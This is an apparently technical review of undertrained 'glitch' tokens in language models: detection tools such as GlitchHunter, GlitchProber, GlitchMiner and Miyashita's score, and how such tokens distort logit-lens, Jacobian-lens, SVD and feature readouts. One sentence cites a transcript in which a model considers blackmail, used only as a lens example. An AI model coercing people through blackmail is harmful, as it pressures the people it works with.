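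Differences in text processing also produce undertrained tokens. Yi 9B has tokens such as "nConsequently" and "nInterestingly", which may come from line breaks written as "\n" that lost their backslash. In GPT-2, the tab and carriage return characters appear to be untrained, which suggests that the developers cleaned the training text in a way that users' prompts aren't cleaned. The main undertrained tokens in Mistral's models are runs of punctuation that end in a carriage return.

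### Other signals

Land and Bartolo's scores depend on whether a model ties its embeddings and how it applies weight decay. Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) instead rely on their observation, in *Glitch Tokens in Large Language Models*, that glitch tokens tend to lie close together in embedding space. Their tool, GlitchHunter, connects every token to its 50 nearest neighbours, divides the resulting network into clusters, and prompts the model with a 5% sample from each. It keeps the clusters in which sampled tokens fail and repeats the process until the set stops shrinking. On eight models, GlitchHunter found 63% of the tokens that an exhaustive test had identified.

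Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2024) built GlitchProber, which uses a model's attention weights and feed-forward activations to predict which tokens it will fail to repeat. They prompt the model to repeat a random 10% of its vocabulary and label each token by whether it succeeds. They record these values from selected layers (19 to 28 of the 32 in Llama 2 7B), compress them to 75 numbers, and train a classifier to separate the two groups. The classifier then screens the rest of the vocabulary, which takes an average of 89 minutes per model, compared with almost 27 hours for testing every token.

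GlitchProber's reported precision, the share of flagged tokens that are real glitch tokens, is 100%. This is little evidence about undertraining, because the tool tests each flagged token with the same repetition prompt that defines a glitch token. Its recall, the share of all glitch tokens that it finds, is 64%. That figure is uncertain, because 100% precision and 64% recall imply a combined F1 score of at most 0.78, but the paper's abstract reports 0.86.

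GlitchMiner, from Wu, Gao and colleagues (2024), searches for tokens that leave the model unsure what to write. It asks the model to repeat a token $t$ and calculates the entropy of the prediction at the point where the token should appear:

$$H(t) = -\sum_v p(v\mid t)\,\log p(v\mid t)$$

Entropy is zero when the model gives one token all the probability and largest when it spreads the probability evenly. Calculating entropy for every token in the vocabulary would be slow, so GlitchMiner starts at one token and uses the gradient to estimate the entropy of its 32 nearest neighbours. It calculates the actual entropy of the eight with the highest estimates, moves to the one with the highest value, and repeats. A token counts as a glitch token only if the model fails to repeat it under three differently worded prompts.

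Wu and colleagues compared GlitchMiner with two earlier methods on ten models. In the first 1,000 tokens each method proposed, GlitchMiner found an average of 612 glitch tokens, Land and Bartolo's ranking found 554, and GlitchHunter found 41. Zhang and colleagues also got poor results from GlitchHunter, with a recall of 27% on five models. Both groups were promoting their own tools, but two separate poor results suggest that the clustering GlitchHunter relies on is not a dependable signal. Clustering should also fail in models trained without weight decay, because the input embeddings of tokens absent from the training data are still random and need not be close together.

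The simple ranking by weights found more glitch tokens than GlitchMiner in the first 1,000 for Llama 3.1 8B (664 against 568) and in the first 2,000 for Qwen2.5 7B (1,893 against 1,839). The Qwen2.5 result also supports the suspicion that a 2% shortlist is too short for that family, because 95% of the ranking's first 2,000 tokens failed. GlitchMiner did much better on Llama 2 7B, where it found 532 in the first 2,000 and the ranking found 186. GlitchMiner probably misses tokens that the model confidently mistakes for others. For example, GPT-3.5 wrote "romantic" when Li and colleagues asked it to repeat "romatic", and a model can make that kind of error without being uncertain.

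### A score from the output weights alone

Miyashita (2026), in *Check Your LLM's Secret Dictionary!*, proposes a score that requires no prompts and no reference tokens. It starts from the singular value decomposition of the unembedding matrix, $W = ASV^\top$. The columns $v_k$ of $V$ are directions at right angles to one another, the singular values $S_k$ describe how strongly the matrix as a whole extends along each direction, and $A_{ik}$ is the share of token $i$ in direction $k$. The Weighted Projection Score adds up the absolute values:

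$$\mathrm{WPS}(i) = \sum_k S_k\,|A_{ik}|$$

Tokens that score more than two standard deviations below the average become candidates. Miyashita interprets a low score as a sign that a token hardly takes part in the main directions of the matrix. But the formula simplifies. Multiplying $W$ by $v_k$ shows that $S_kA_{ik}$ is just the dot product $u_i\cdot v_k$, so

$$\mathrm{WPS}(i) = \sum_k |u_i\cdot v_k| \qquad\text{and}\qquad \|u_i\| \;\le\; \mathrm{WPS}(i) \;\le\; \sqrt{d}\,\|u_i\|$$

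where $d$ is the number of entries in the vector. The singular values no longer appear as separate weights. The score is the sum of the absolute coordinates of the output embedding after a rotation, and it mostly measures the embedding's length.

A low score therefore helps identify undertrained tokens only in models where those tokens have short output embeddings. In GPT-2, many of the longest output embeddings belong to rare tokens, so the score would tend to rank those tokens as the least suspicious. This prediction is based on the algebra and the published norms, because Miyashita's tests covered only GPT-OSS-120B, Gemma-2-2B and Qwen2.5-1.5B.

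The score identified real problems in GPT-OSS-120B. The lowest-scoring tokens are reserved entries at the end of the vocabulary, followed by Chinese gambling and lottery spam and a glitch token that Chinese and Japanese users already knew about. In Gemma-2-2B, the lowest-scoring tokens are mostly single characters and control characters, which look like redundant entries in the tokenizer. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, they include Thai words for "that" and "have". These words are common in Thai, so either the tokenizer seldom uses those tokens or the score is wrong about them.

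Miyashita's cutoff selects 4.9% of the vocabulary in GPT-OSS-120B, 3.9% in Qwen2.5-1.5B and 2.2% in Gemma-2-2B. If the scores followed a bell curve, 2.3% of them would fall below the cutoff even in a model with no undertrained tokens, so the number of candidates is not an estimate of the number of undertrained tokens. Miyashita did not measure precision or recall.

### Why counts for one model disagree

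Land and Bartolo confirmed 20 undertrained tokens in Llama 2 7B. In the chat version of the same model, Wu and colleagues found 532 glitch tokens among the first 2,000 tokens they tried. For that version, the precision and recall figures from Li and colleagues imply about 2,300, and Zhang and colleagues counted 6,425, a fifth of the vocabulary.

Most of this gap comes from differences between the tests. Zhang and colleagues gave the model one attempt to repeat each token, with no examples, and counted any inexact answer as a failure. Li and colleagues required the model to pass three tasks (repeating the token, spelling it out and giving its length), but they included worked examples and supplied the beginning of the answer, and far fewer tokens failed. Land and Bartolo gave the model the most help and counted a token as passing even if its probability never rose above a few percent.

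The most recent counts have the same difficulty. *GlitchPatch* (Tang, Qi and colleagues, 2026) tested every token in the vocabularies of ten models on repetition, spelling and length, and labelled it a glitch token if the model failed any of the three tests.

| Model | Fails repetition | Fails any of the three tasks | Share of vocabulary failing any |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 16,884 | 29,451 | 11.9% |
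| GLM-4.7-Flash | 12,204 | 20,444 | 13.2% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 21,740 | 36,045 | 13.8% |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 23,464 | 48,287 | 18.4% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 10,049 | 15,878 | 12.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 11,733 | 22,026 | 17.2% |

These numbers do not show that undertrained tokens have become more common since 2024. Land and Bartolo confirmed 556 undertrained tokens in Llama 3 8B. Llama 3.1 8B has a vocabulary of the same size, yet the count here is 40 times as high. Most of the newer models fail less often than Llama 3.1 8B, but that could be because they are better at spelling and counting. In each of the ten models, between 15% and 29% of the glitch tokens failed only the length task. The smaller Llama and Gemma models also fail more often than the larger ones that share their tokenizers.

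Two results from Li and colleagues also suggest that loose tests flag many adequately trained tokens. Averaged across models, the glitch tokens they identified make up more than 2% of the text in three popular collections of instructions and conversations. Tokens that common are unlikely to be rare in training data. And the chat versions of Llama 2 7B and 13B, which share a tokenizer and training data, have only 1,070 glitch tokens in common, an overlap of 34%. If training frequency determined which tokens fail, the two lists should overlap much more.

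Some of the additional failures may still be related to milder undertraining. One glitch token in Qwen3.8-27B is "rastructure", a fragment that the tokenizer normally merges into "Infrastructure". According to Miyashita, research on a method called LiteToken found that such leftovers make up about 10% of the tokens in major tokenizers. A model could easily have trouble repeating a fragment it has rarely seen alone, but nobody has tested how much of the 2026 counts this explains.

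When a model's weights are private, researchers can only test its behaviour. Land and Bartolo asked several such models to reformat a list of strings without changing the strings themselves. OpenAI's models before GPT-4o could not copy many of the suspected tokens, and Claude 2.1 also failed on some, but the Claude 3 models copied all of those tested. Tang and colleagues cite user reports of glitches in GPT-6 and Claude Opus 5. A garbled answer alone does not prove that an undertrained token caused it.

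### False alarms and misses

Some tokens appear in training only as input. For example, a model processes the marker that begins a document millions of times but never has to predict it, so the marker's input embedding is well trained but its output embedding is not. The repetition test also flags this marker. In Jamba, a model from AI21, the start marker has clearly been in the training data, yet its highest output probability is about $10^{-8}$. The flag is appropriate for a vocabulary readout, which uses output embeddings, but it is a false alarm for a prompt search, which uses input embeddings.

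A model can also fail to repeat a token for reasons unrelated to its embedding. GPT-4 refused to repeat an offensive word, and Li and colleagues recorded this as a glitch. Llama 2 13B changed the common German word "wurden" to "werden". Models strongly biased toward English may translate a foreign word instead of copying it. Testing several prompts, as Wu and colleagues do, removes failures that depend on one wording, but not refusals or translations that occur with every prompt.

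Land and Bartolo acknowledge that their repetitive prompts and strict threshold miss some tokens that cause errors in normal use. Ranking by input norm fails when tokens absent from the training data have ordinary norms, as in the first version of OLMo. A token may also behave unusually for reasons unrelated to training frequency. In *Sticking to the Mean*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025) found 868 "sticky" tokens across 40 text embedding models, which turn a whole sentence into one vector. Repeatedly inserting a sticky token into a sentence pulls that sentence's similarity to other sentences towards a typical value for the model. Many sticky tokens are placeholders or fragments, but others are ordinary words such as "carpet" and "human".

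*Fishing for Magikarp* deliberately leaves unreachable tokens and partial characters out of its repetition test, so its confirmed totals exclude them even when they are completely untrained. This is the largest omission in its counts. These tokens still have rows in the unembedding matrix, so a vocabulary readout scores them too. In Command R, the unreachable emoji alone outnumber the 306 confirmed tokens by more than four to one.

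## How rare tokens enter the logit lens and its successors

To appear at the top of a vocabulary readout, an undertrained token needs a higher logit than tens of thousands of other tokens. The formula for the logit allows this in three ways. There is little direct evidence that it happens, because studies of readouts rarely check whether the strange tokens in them are undertrained.

### How a nonsense token can score highest

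Everything under this heading is derivation, and the numbers in the examples are invented. Write $s$ for the normalised state that the readout compares with the output embeddings. The logit of token $i$ is

$$z_i = u_i\cdot s = \|u_i\|\,\|s\|\cos\theta_i$$

where $\theta_i$ is the angle between the two vectors. The norm of the state is the same for every token, so the ranking depends only on the norm of each row and its cosine with the state.

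The state also splits into two parts. Let $\hat m$ be a vector of length 1 that points along the average final state, $a$ the amount of $s$ in that direction, and $r$ the remainder, which is at right angles to it:

$$s = a\,\hat m + r \qquad\qquad z_i = a\,(u_i\cdot\hat m) + u_i\cdot r$$

The product $u_i\cdot\hat m$ reflects how probable the token is in general. It is high for common tokens and very low for undertrained ones, which training has pushed in the direction opposite to $\hat m$. The remainder $r$ contains the information specific to the text. At the model's output, $a$ is positive on average, but it may not be for a vector from a middle layer.

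A long unembedding row can produce the highest logit even when another row aligns better with the hidden state. This happened with " xqz" in the toy model because its vector was twice as long as the others.

The effect is strongest when the state matches nothing in the vocabulary. In a space of 1,600 dimensions, the cosine between two unrelated vectors is typically about 0.025 in size. Among 50,000 rows of equal length, the best chance match is about 4.2 times that size. A row twice as long gets the same score from a cosine only 2.1 times the typical size, which about 1.8% of rows reach by chance. If 1,000 of the rows are twice as long as the rest, around 18 of them will outscore the best ordinary row and fill the top of the list. This is only a rough estimate, because real embeddings don't point in random directions. Which tokens benefit depends on the model, since the longest rows belong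 to rare tokens in some models but not in others.

An output embedding of almost zero length can rank first without matching the state, because its logit is close to zero for every state and the other logits may all be negative. For example, if a state gives " hot" a logit of −6 and " tea" a logit of −9, a near-zero " xqz" comes first, though it would come last for the opposite state, which gives 6 and 9. This should be uncommon among undertrained tokens, since most of the output embeddings that Liu and colleagues sampled had kept a substantial length even when the input embedding had collapsed. The reserved tokens of GPT-OSS-120B are better candidates for this effect, because they came lowest on Miyashita's score, which mostly measures length.

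The common direction can raise the logits of many undertrained tokens at once. In the table, the first entry of each vector is its component along the average final state, and the second represents all other directions.

| Token | Output embedding | Logit for a final state (3, 2) | Logit for an intermediate state (−1, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| " tea" | (0.5, 1) | 3.5 | 0.5 |
| " xqz" | (−1, 0.1) | −2.8 | 1.1 |
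| " vbk" | (−1, −0.1) | −3.2 | 0.9 |

At the final layer, the shared component ranks both nonsense tokens far below " tea". The first entry of the intermediate state has the opposite sign, so the same component now ranks both at the top, even though their rows are slightly shorter than the row for " tea".

These cases should look different in the readouts. A token with a long row reaches the top of the list by itself, and ranks near the bottom for states that point the opposite way. A token with a near-zero row has almost the same logit in every readout. The common direction makes a group of unrelated nonsense tokens appear together.

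### The logit, tuned and Jacobian lenses

Each layer of a model adds an update to the residual stream, so the final state is the intermediate state plus all the later updates. The logit lens sets those updates to zero. Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, replaced this assumption with a correction learned separately for each layer. The Jacobian lens of Gurnee and colleagues uses an average derivative instead. With $N$ for the final normalisation and $W_U$ for the unembedding matrix, the logits are

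$$\text{logit lens: } W_U N(h_\ell) \qquad \text{tuned lens: } W_U N(A_\ell h_\ell + b_\ell) \qquad \text{Jacobian lens: } W_U N(J_\ell h_\ell)$$

Belrose and colleagues train the matrix $A_\ell$ and the vector $b_\ell$ to make the readout at layer $\ell$ match the model's final prediction as closely as possible. The matrix $J_\ell$ needs no training of this kind. Write $x$ for the intermediate vector at one position, and $y$ for the final vector at that position or a later one. The entry of $J_\ell$ in row $p$ and column $q$ is

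$$(J_\ell)_{pq} = \text{average of } \frac{\partial y_p}{\partial x_q}$$

It records how much a small change to entry $q$ of the intermediate vector changes entry $p$ of the final vector. Gurnee and colleagues average these values over positions and over 1,000 prompts of 128 tokens. Because the average covers later positions, the lens can pick up words the model might produce later, as well as the next word.

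All three lenses end by applying the same output embeddings, so a long or near-zero row can affect any of them, but they differ in the vector they compare with those rows. Belrose and colleagues note that the later updates may be far from zero on average, and that a model can learn to rely on this average as a constant. The logit lens omits this constant. If the constant points along the average final state, omitting it lowers $a$ and raises every undertrained token relative to the common ones.

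The Jacobian lens leaves out a constant too. Write $f$ for the computation from layer $\ell$ to the end. A linear approximation around some typical state $h_0$ is

$$f(h)\approx f(h_0)+J(h-h_0) = Jh + \big(f(h_0)-Jh_0\big)$$

and the lens keeps only $Jh$. Yan, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts*, analyse the Jacobian lens as a first-order approximation with a bias of its own, and report that a simple modification makes it much better at finding the right intermediate concepts. The tuned lens can learn the missing constant as part of $b_\ell$. The algebra therefore predicts more common tokens in its early readouts than in those of the other lenses.

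A measurement on Claude Sonnet 4.5 by Gurnee and colleagues fits this prediction. In the first third of the model, the tuned lens's matrix is effectively the identity, so it leaves the state unchanged. When they removed $b_\ell$, the tuned and logit lenses gave almost the same readouts. At those depths, the two lenses therefore differ almost entirely by a shift that is the same for every input.

The tuned lens predicts the model's next token better than the logit lens or the Jacobian lens, but this makes it less useful for finding intermediate steps. Gurnee and colleagues built six sets of prompts, each requiring a known concept that appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. The Jacobian lens found the concept most reliably on all six. Its lead over the logit lens was small on multi-step recall and word association, but large on tasks such as multilingual prompts and poetry. The tuned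 lens came last because it tends to predict the answer early. On the multi-step prompts, removing a Jacobian-lens direction also changed the model's output about twice as much as removing the matching direction from either other lens, which is better evidence that the model uses what the lens reads.

### Unreadable results in practice

On a prompt that required the model to identify a planet before naming its colour, the Jacobian lens showed "color", then "Mars", then "red". The logit lens also showed "Mars" and "red" in later layers, but it returned "vah", "valea" and "general" in the first 58% of the model's depth. On a protein sequence and a face drawn in text characters, the logit lens gave mostly noise at every depth.

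"Vah" and "valea" look like fragments that might be undertrained, but outsiders can't check because Anthropic has not released the weights or the training counts. "General" is an ordinary English word, so undertraining cannot explain the whole list.

The Jacobian lens also produces unreadable results. In roughly the first third of the model, its output is as noisy as the logit lens's. Gurnee and colleagues also found that taking the derivative through the last block sometimes adds noisy tokens, so by default they stop one block earlier. They suggest that the last block specialises in adjusting next-token predictions and holds less meaning. If those adjustments include making rare tokens less probable in general, the derivative would be sensitive along the common direction, and some of the noise would be undertrained tokens. This is conjecture, because they do not say which tokens were noisy.

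Even at the depths where the lens works best, its developers cannot make sense of some of its top tokens. They list three possible reasons: noise from averaging the derivatives, concepts without a single-token name, and real content they fail to recognise. They have not studied these cases systematically. Their list omits undertrained output embeddings, but nothing they report rules out this cause.

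The best measurement of how strongly a readout is biased towards particular tokens was made on an older model, GPT-Neo-2.7B. Belrose and colleagues averaged the probability of each token over many texts, once using the logit lens and once using the model's final layer, and measured the divergence between the two averages. An unbiased lens would score zero. The logit lens scored about 4 to 5 bits at most layers, whereas the final predictions of Pythia-160M and Pythia-12B, which differ greatly in size, diverge by only 0.0068 bits. The tuned lens scored much lower than the logit lens. These results show that the logit lens has a large, systematic bias, but the score sums differences over the whole vocabulary, so it doesn't show whether the favoured tokens are rare.

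Gupta, Yeung and colleagues (2025), in *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?*, grouped tokens by their frequency in English Wikipedia and recorded which group the highest-scoring token belonged to at each layer of four models. With the tuned lens, more than 75% of the top tokens at the first layer of Pythia-6.9B were among the ten most common tokens, compared with 33% of the model's final predictions. With the logit lens, most of the top tokens at early layers were outside the 1,000 most common.

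A missing constant would produce this pattern. So would chance, as Gupta and colleagues note, because that last group contains nearly the whole vocabulary. A token picked at random from Pythia's roughly 50,000 would fall outside the top 1,000 about 98% of the time. The group also includes many ordinary words, which make up 35–40% of the Wikipedia text, so the result is not evidence about undertrained tokens in particular.

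### Mismatched layers and missing words

The usual explanation for unreadable early layers is that the model represents information differently at different depths. *The Latin Substrate* (2026), a study of how models choose between writing systems, notes that training never prepares intermediate states for the unembedding matrix, so it uses the logit lens only on the last ten layers. Belrose and colleagues found that the covariance of hidden states in Pythia-12B drifts steadily from layer to layer. They also found that in more than half the layers of BLOOM and OPT-125M, the logit lens's top result was often the input token itself. Tied models are prone to this because the residual stream starts as the input token's row of the shared matrix.

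The Jacobian lens provides the strongest evidence for a mismatch. It uses the same output embeddings as the logit lens, yet recovers sensible words at depths where the logit lens finds fragments. If the embedding rows alone were at fault, changing only the map between layers would not have helped. The R-Lens, described later in *U-Space* (2026), provides further evidence. It changes how the derivative is calculated to limit the build-up of errors, and it reads earlier layers more cleanly.

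But a mismatch and an odd set of rows are compatible explanations. A mismatch explains why the vector carries no readable word, while which meaningless token comes first depends on the lengths and directions of the rows. In the chance calculation above, a state that matched nothing still produced a list full of long rows.

Some early states may contain no relevant information. *Steering off Course* (Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues, 2025) tracked the logit-lens probabilities of correct and incorrect answers to factual questions. Both stayed low and then rose sharply at the same layer, so the earlier readouts gave little indication of which answer the model would prefer.

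A different kind of fragment appears when the vocabulary has no token for a whole word, such as "blackmail", so a token readout cannot list it. On a transcript in which a model considers blackmail, the Jacobian lens showed "black" and "ext" (apparently the start of "extortion"), and on a question about photosynthesis it showed "phot". The template lens, which Gurnee and colleagues built from whole words, found both words in full. In a larger comparison of 126 prompts, the Jacobian lens became much less reliable as the hidden word grew longer, while the template lens did not. This is good evidence that missing words explain fragments that begin a relevant word, but it doesn't explain other fragments, such as "valea" in a question about a planet.

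A token that looks out of place may also be correct, so a foreign token in an English readout is not always noise. When Qwen3.6-27B reads a pun or another ambiguous sentence, a Jacobian lens often lists a Chinese token meaning "what does this mean". Pushing the model's internal state away from that token's direction makes the model more likely to take the pun literally.

### The pull towards common tokens

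Readouts can also have the opposite error, favouring common tokens. In *Outlier dimensions favor frequent tokens in language models*, Macocco, Graichen and colleagues (2025) looked for entries of the last-layer state that take extreme values for at least half of all inputs. They found between 4 and 38 of these outlier dimensions, out of several thousand entries, in each of eight models.

To learn what these entries do, they split each logit into the contribution of the outlier dimensions $O$ and that of all the others:

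$$z_i = \sum_{k\in O} u_{ik}\,s_k + \sum_{k\notin O} u_{ik}\,s_k$$

In Pythia-12B, the 36 outlier dimensions contributed about as much to the logits of words like "the" as the other 5,084 dimensions combined. With only those 36 kept, the model predicted "the" for 15,272 of 50,000 texts and used just 195 different tokens overall. Setting the 36 to zero instead lowered accuracy from 43.0% to 34.3% and raised the number of different tokens predicted from 7,504 to 11,116. Removing 36 random dimensions made almost no difference. Four other models behaved similarly, but OPT-13B, Gemma-9B and Stable-12B each departed from the pattern in some way.

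This experiment comes closest to directly testing the common direction. Setting the outlier dimensions to zero removes a component that the final state nearly always has, and the model then predicts rarer tokens more often, as the algebra implies. Most of these dimensions are not outliers in earlier layers, so a logit lens applied there lacks much of their boost to common words. But Macocco and colleagues measured a general shift towards less frequent tokens; they did not measure whether undertrained tokens appeared.

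GPT-2 has a second source of bias towards common tokens, in its final normalisation. Its LayerNorm subtracts the average $\mu$ of the state's entries, divides by their spread $\sigma$, multiplies by learned gains $\gamma$ and adds a learned constant vector $\beta$. The logit is therefore

$$z_i = u_i\cdot\left(\gamma\odot\frac{h-\mu}{\sigma}\right) + u_i\cdot\beta$$

where $\odot$ means multiplying entry by entry. The last term is a fixed bonus or penalty for each token, whatever the lens is reading. *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel* uses it as a stand-in for how probable a token is in general. An informal replication of the Jacobian lens on GPT-2 small found a correlation of 0.656 between this term and the logarithm of each token's frequency in a sample of 300,000 tokens.

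The bonus strongly affects how good a lens appears to be. The replication scored each lens by how highly it ranked the token the model eventually predicted. At the first layer, removing the bonus worsened the logit lens's median rank from 43 to 910 and the Jacobian lens's from 2,759 to 40,992, in a vocabulary of 50,257. A lens can thus score well at early layers just by ranking common tokens highly. Keeping only the largest 1% of the entries in $J$ also seemed to improve the Jacobian lens, but its output had only nine different top tokens over 60 prompts, all fillers such as commas.

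The replication's main result was that the Jacobian lens did worse than the logit lens at all 11 layers tested in GPT-2 small and at 22 of 23 in GPT-2 medium. This doesn't contradict Gurnee and colleagues, who also found the Jacobian lens worst at predicting the next token and designed it for another purpose. The replication covered two small models from 2019, fitted $J$ on at most 150 sequences in its main tests, and did not test for intermediate concepts. Its result for the constant term doesn't apply to models that use RMSNorm, which has no such term. A side finding that may apply more widely is that leaving the first 32 positions out of the average improved the early median ranks about twentyfold, from 8,320 to 408. The very large activations at the start of a text are a likely reason.

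The constant in GPT-2 guards against undertrained tokens by lowering their logits in every readout. A researcher who subtracts it to stop common words from dominating the list also removes that protection.

The same constant, $\beta$, determines almost the entire readout when the vector is extremely short. LayerNorm adds a tiny number to its denominator to prevent division by zero, so it cannot scale such a vector up to normal length. This probably explains why *Backward Lens* (2024), which applied the logit lens to training gradients, found that vectors close to zero gave the same tokens as the zero vector. Rescaling the vectors before applying the lens produced more tokens related to the target word "Paris" in GPT-2 medium, and fewer unclear ones such as "VIDIA".

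Evidence from the tuned lens is harder to interpret. Gupta and colleagues argue that early layers do predict common words, because the model has too little information about the context to do better. To check that the lens had not created the pattern, they retrained it with the influence of the word "the" cut by a factor of 1,000, and "the" was still the second most frequent top token in the early layers. But common tokens share a direction in the unembedding matrix, so training on the other common words could still have pointed $b_\ell$ in that direction and raised the logit of "the" too. Results from a different model, Sonnet 4.5, make this explanation more likely, since $b_\ell$ accounts for nearly all of the tuned lens's early-layer advantage there.

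### A test that would separate the causes

Researchers could test whether undertrained tokens appear unusually often in logit lens readings by using an open model whose undertrained tokens have already been listed. They would save a large set of intermediate vectors, read each one with the logit lens, and count how often the listed tokens reach the top ten. If the tokens' share of top-ten places is no larger than their share of the vocabulary, there is no special problem to explain. If it is larger, the researchers can change one part of the calculation at a time to look for the cause.

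| Change to the readout | If the strange tokens disappear, the likely cause is |
|---|---|
| Shorten the longest output embeddings to the median length | Long rows |
| Remove rows of almost zero length | Near-zero rows |
| Set the state's share along the average final state to its usual final-layer value | The common direction |
| Use the Jacobian lens with the same output embeddings | Mismatch between layers |
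| Use directions for whole words | Concepts without a single-token name |

More than one change might remove the same token, since a token with a long row often ranks highly because the vector is mismatched. Applying the changes in combination would show how much each contributes. The researcher would also need to check that sensible words remain on the list, because a change that scrambles the whole list would remove the strange tokens too.

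No published study appears to have run this test. Gupta and colleagues came closest, but they put all tokens outside the 1,000 most common into one group. They could answer the first part of the question with readouts they have already computed by dividing that group into ordinary words, rare words and known undertrained tokens.

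## Reading meaning from output weights and learned directions

The logit lens applies the output embeddings to a state that the model computed from a particular text. Researchers also use these embeddings to interpret directions that aren't tied to any one text. They compute $u_i\cdot v$ for the direction $v$ and every token's output embedding $u_i$, then label the direction with the highest-scoring tokens. The direction can come from the output matrix itself, a dictionary of learned features, or a steering vector.

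Undertrained tokens are more likely to appear in such labels than in a readout of the model's final state. This is because a direction often lacks the component along the average final state that keeps those tokens' logits low, especially if a researcher made the direction by subtracting one average state from another. Suppose a final state gives " tea" a logit of 12 and " xqz" a logit of −8, and adding $v$ raises the first by 1 and the second by 3. The label for $v$ is " xqz" because that token has the larger dot product with $v$. But the label is a poor guide to what $v$ does, since " tea" still has a much higher logit than " xqz" after the addition, 13 compared with −5.

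### Singular vectors and the long s in Gemma

Miyashita names directions using nothing but the unembedding matrix. Five lines of code compute its singular value decomposition and list, for each direction $v_k$, the 20 tokens with the largest coordinates $u_i\cdot v_k$. To measure how closely the listed rows agree, Miyashita averages the cosine over all 190 pairs:

$$\mathrm{VCS}(k)=\frac{2}{n(n-1)}\sum_{a<b}\frac{u_a\cdot u_b}{\|u_a\|\,\|u_b\|},\qquad n=20$$

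A list can score high without being meaningful. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, lists of Korean characters that share only their script score between 0.62 and 0.66, while a readable list of software terms ("Instances", "Arguments", "Dependencies") in GPT-OSS-120B scores only 0.19.

The highest score in Gemma-2-2B is 0.88. The words listed for that direction include " itſelf", " Houſe" and " Monſieur", spelled with the long s (ſ) that printers used before the nineteenth century. Miyashita infers that Gemma's training data contains enough old printed text to dominate the geometry of the output matrix.

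Long-s tokens appear in the printed lists for three of the first six directions, and six tokens appear in all three lists. The lists probably don't represent three separate groups. A single tight cluster of rows can have large coordinates along several singular directions, even though those directions are perpendicular to one another.

Land and Bartolo had already found long-s tokens in the first Gemma models, including " müſſen" (German for "must"), and had classed many of them as undertrained. That suggests a different explanation for the high cosine, the shared push that training gives to the output rows of tokens that are never correct. Write each such row as a shared part $c$ plus an individual part $n_i$, and suppose that the individual parts have similar lengths and are at right angles to $c$ and to one another. Then

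$$\cos(u_i,u_j)\approx\frac{\|c\|^2}{\|c\|^2+\|n\|^2}$$

Two token vectors reach a cosine of 0.88 when the part they share is only 2.7 times as long as each one's individual part. This can happen even if the tokens have no meaning in common and never appeared in the training data.

A leading singular direction also does not require much text. The square of a singular value is the sum of all the rows' squared coordinates along that direction. The direction with the 0.88 score has a singular value of 61.39, whose square is about 3,770. About 3,770 rows with a coordinate of 1, or 1.5% of Gemma's 256,000 tokens, would produce the same sum. For comparison, Land and Bartolo confirmed 3,161 undertrained tokens in the first Gemma 2B.

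All of Gemma's rows resemble one another somewhat, so a high cosine might be unremarkable. Miyashita gives no figure for randomly chosen rows, but we can estimate a rough upper bound from the published numbers. Since the largest singular value is 409.66, the mean of all the row vectors has a length of at most $409.66/\sqrt{256{,}000}=0.81$. Since the mean Weighted Projection Score is 58.58, the average length of the individual rows is at least $58.58/\sqrt{2{,}304}=1.22$. Dividing the square of the first length by the square of the second gives 0.44, which is roughly the highest average cosine that random pairs could have. The rows for the long-s tokens are therefore much more alike than ordinary rows.

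They are also more alike than well-trained words should be. The list includes nouns, a pronoun and fragments such as " Conſ", which should occur in different contexts. A direction that lists mostly modern French plural adjectives, which share a language and a grammatical form, scores 0.62. This comparison favours the shared push, but not conclusively, because old spelling is itself a context the words share.

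The vocabulary is good evidence that the text used to build the tokenizer included old print, since " Monſieur" could hardly have become a single token otherwise. But the developers may have left most of that text out of the model's training data, as happened with the Reddit usernames in GPT-2's vocabulary. Land and Bartolo's result doesn't settle this for Gemma 2, because they tested the first Gemma models and got widely different counts even between those.

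Four measurements on Gemma-2-2B would separate the two explanations:

| Measurement | If the model trained on much old print | If the tokens are undertrained |
|---|---|---|
| Cosine between long-s rows and the average row of unused placeholders, after centring the matrix | Similar to that of other trained words | Close to 1 |
| Repetition prompts for the long-s tokens | The model copies them | The model fails |
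| Probability of the correct next token in a passage printed with the long s | Often high | Almost always very low |
| Number of appearances in the training text | Many | Few or none |

Only Google could supply the last number, but anyone can make the other three measurements with the public weights. The old-print passage is the most informative because it tests whether the model learned to use these tokens in the contexts where they belong.

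Miyashita describes the top tokens of a direction as the ones the model most readily selects when its state points that way. This is algebraically correct, but if a shared push created the cluster, the model's final states generally point the other way, and a list of top tokens would show words the model has learned not to produce. The decomposition also allows both $v_k$ and $-v_k$, so a list that shows only one end depends on which sign the software returns.

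The Korean lists in Qwen2.5-1.5B may have the same cause, since some of the undertrained tokens in Qwen1.5 are rare Korean syllables. Miyashita instead attributes the lists to a large volume of Korean text that the model didn't organise by meaning. Miyashita withheld the full token lists for Qwen because some contain offensive vocabulary, so readers would have to repeat the analysis to compare them with the known undertrained tokens.

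### Labels for learned features

A sparse autoencoder is a small network that rewrites an internal state as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary:

$$h\approx b+\sum_j a_j d_j$$

Each direction $d_j$ is a feature, and most of the amounts $a_j$ are zero for any one state. Researchers can label a feature by the texts that activate it, or by the tokens with the highest $u_i\cdot d_j$.

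The second kind of label covers only the feature's direct effect on the output. A feature in an early layer may work entirely by changing what later layers do, so its direction need not resemble any output embedding. The list then consists of chance matches, which favor tokens with long rows. *Query Lens* (Lee, Bang and colleagues, 2026) combines the inputs that activate a feature with the outputs it promotes, including effects that pass through later parts of the model. Comparing inputs and outputs also helps check strange labels. If a feature responds to ordinary recipes but its output list starts with a username, the list is more doubtful than the inputs.

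### How often steering vectors are readable

In *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Gemma 3 12B on examples that only hinted at a fact or a preference, then tested whether the model could state it. They trained a small add-on to a single layer and found that it added nearly the same direction, apart from its sign, at every text position they examined. The add-on was in effect a steering vector, so they averaged its outputs and read the result with the unembedding matrix.

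The vector from training the model to choose safe options was readable. Its top ten tokens included "cautious", "lowering", "reductions" and words for "reduce" or "less" in several languages, though the tenth was "clarinet". The researchers judged by hand how many top tokens concerned risk or safety at each layer from 20 to 29. The share fell roughly in line with how well the fine-tuning worked at each layer. Vectors trained directly, without the add-on, were less readable but still had many relevant tokens.

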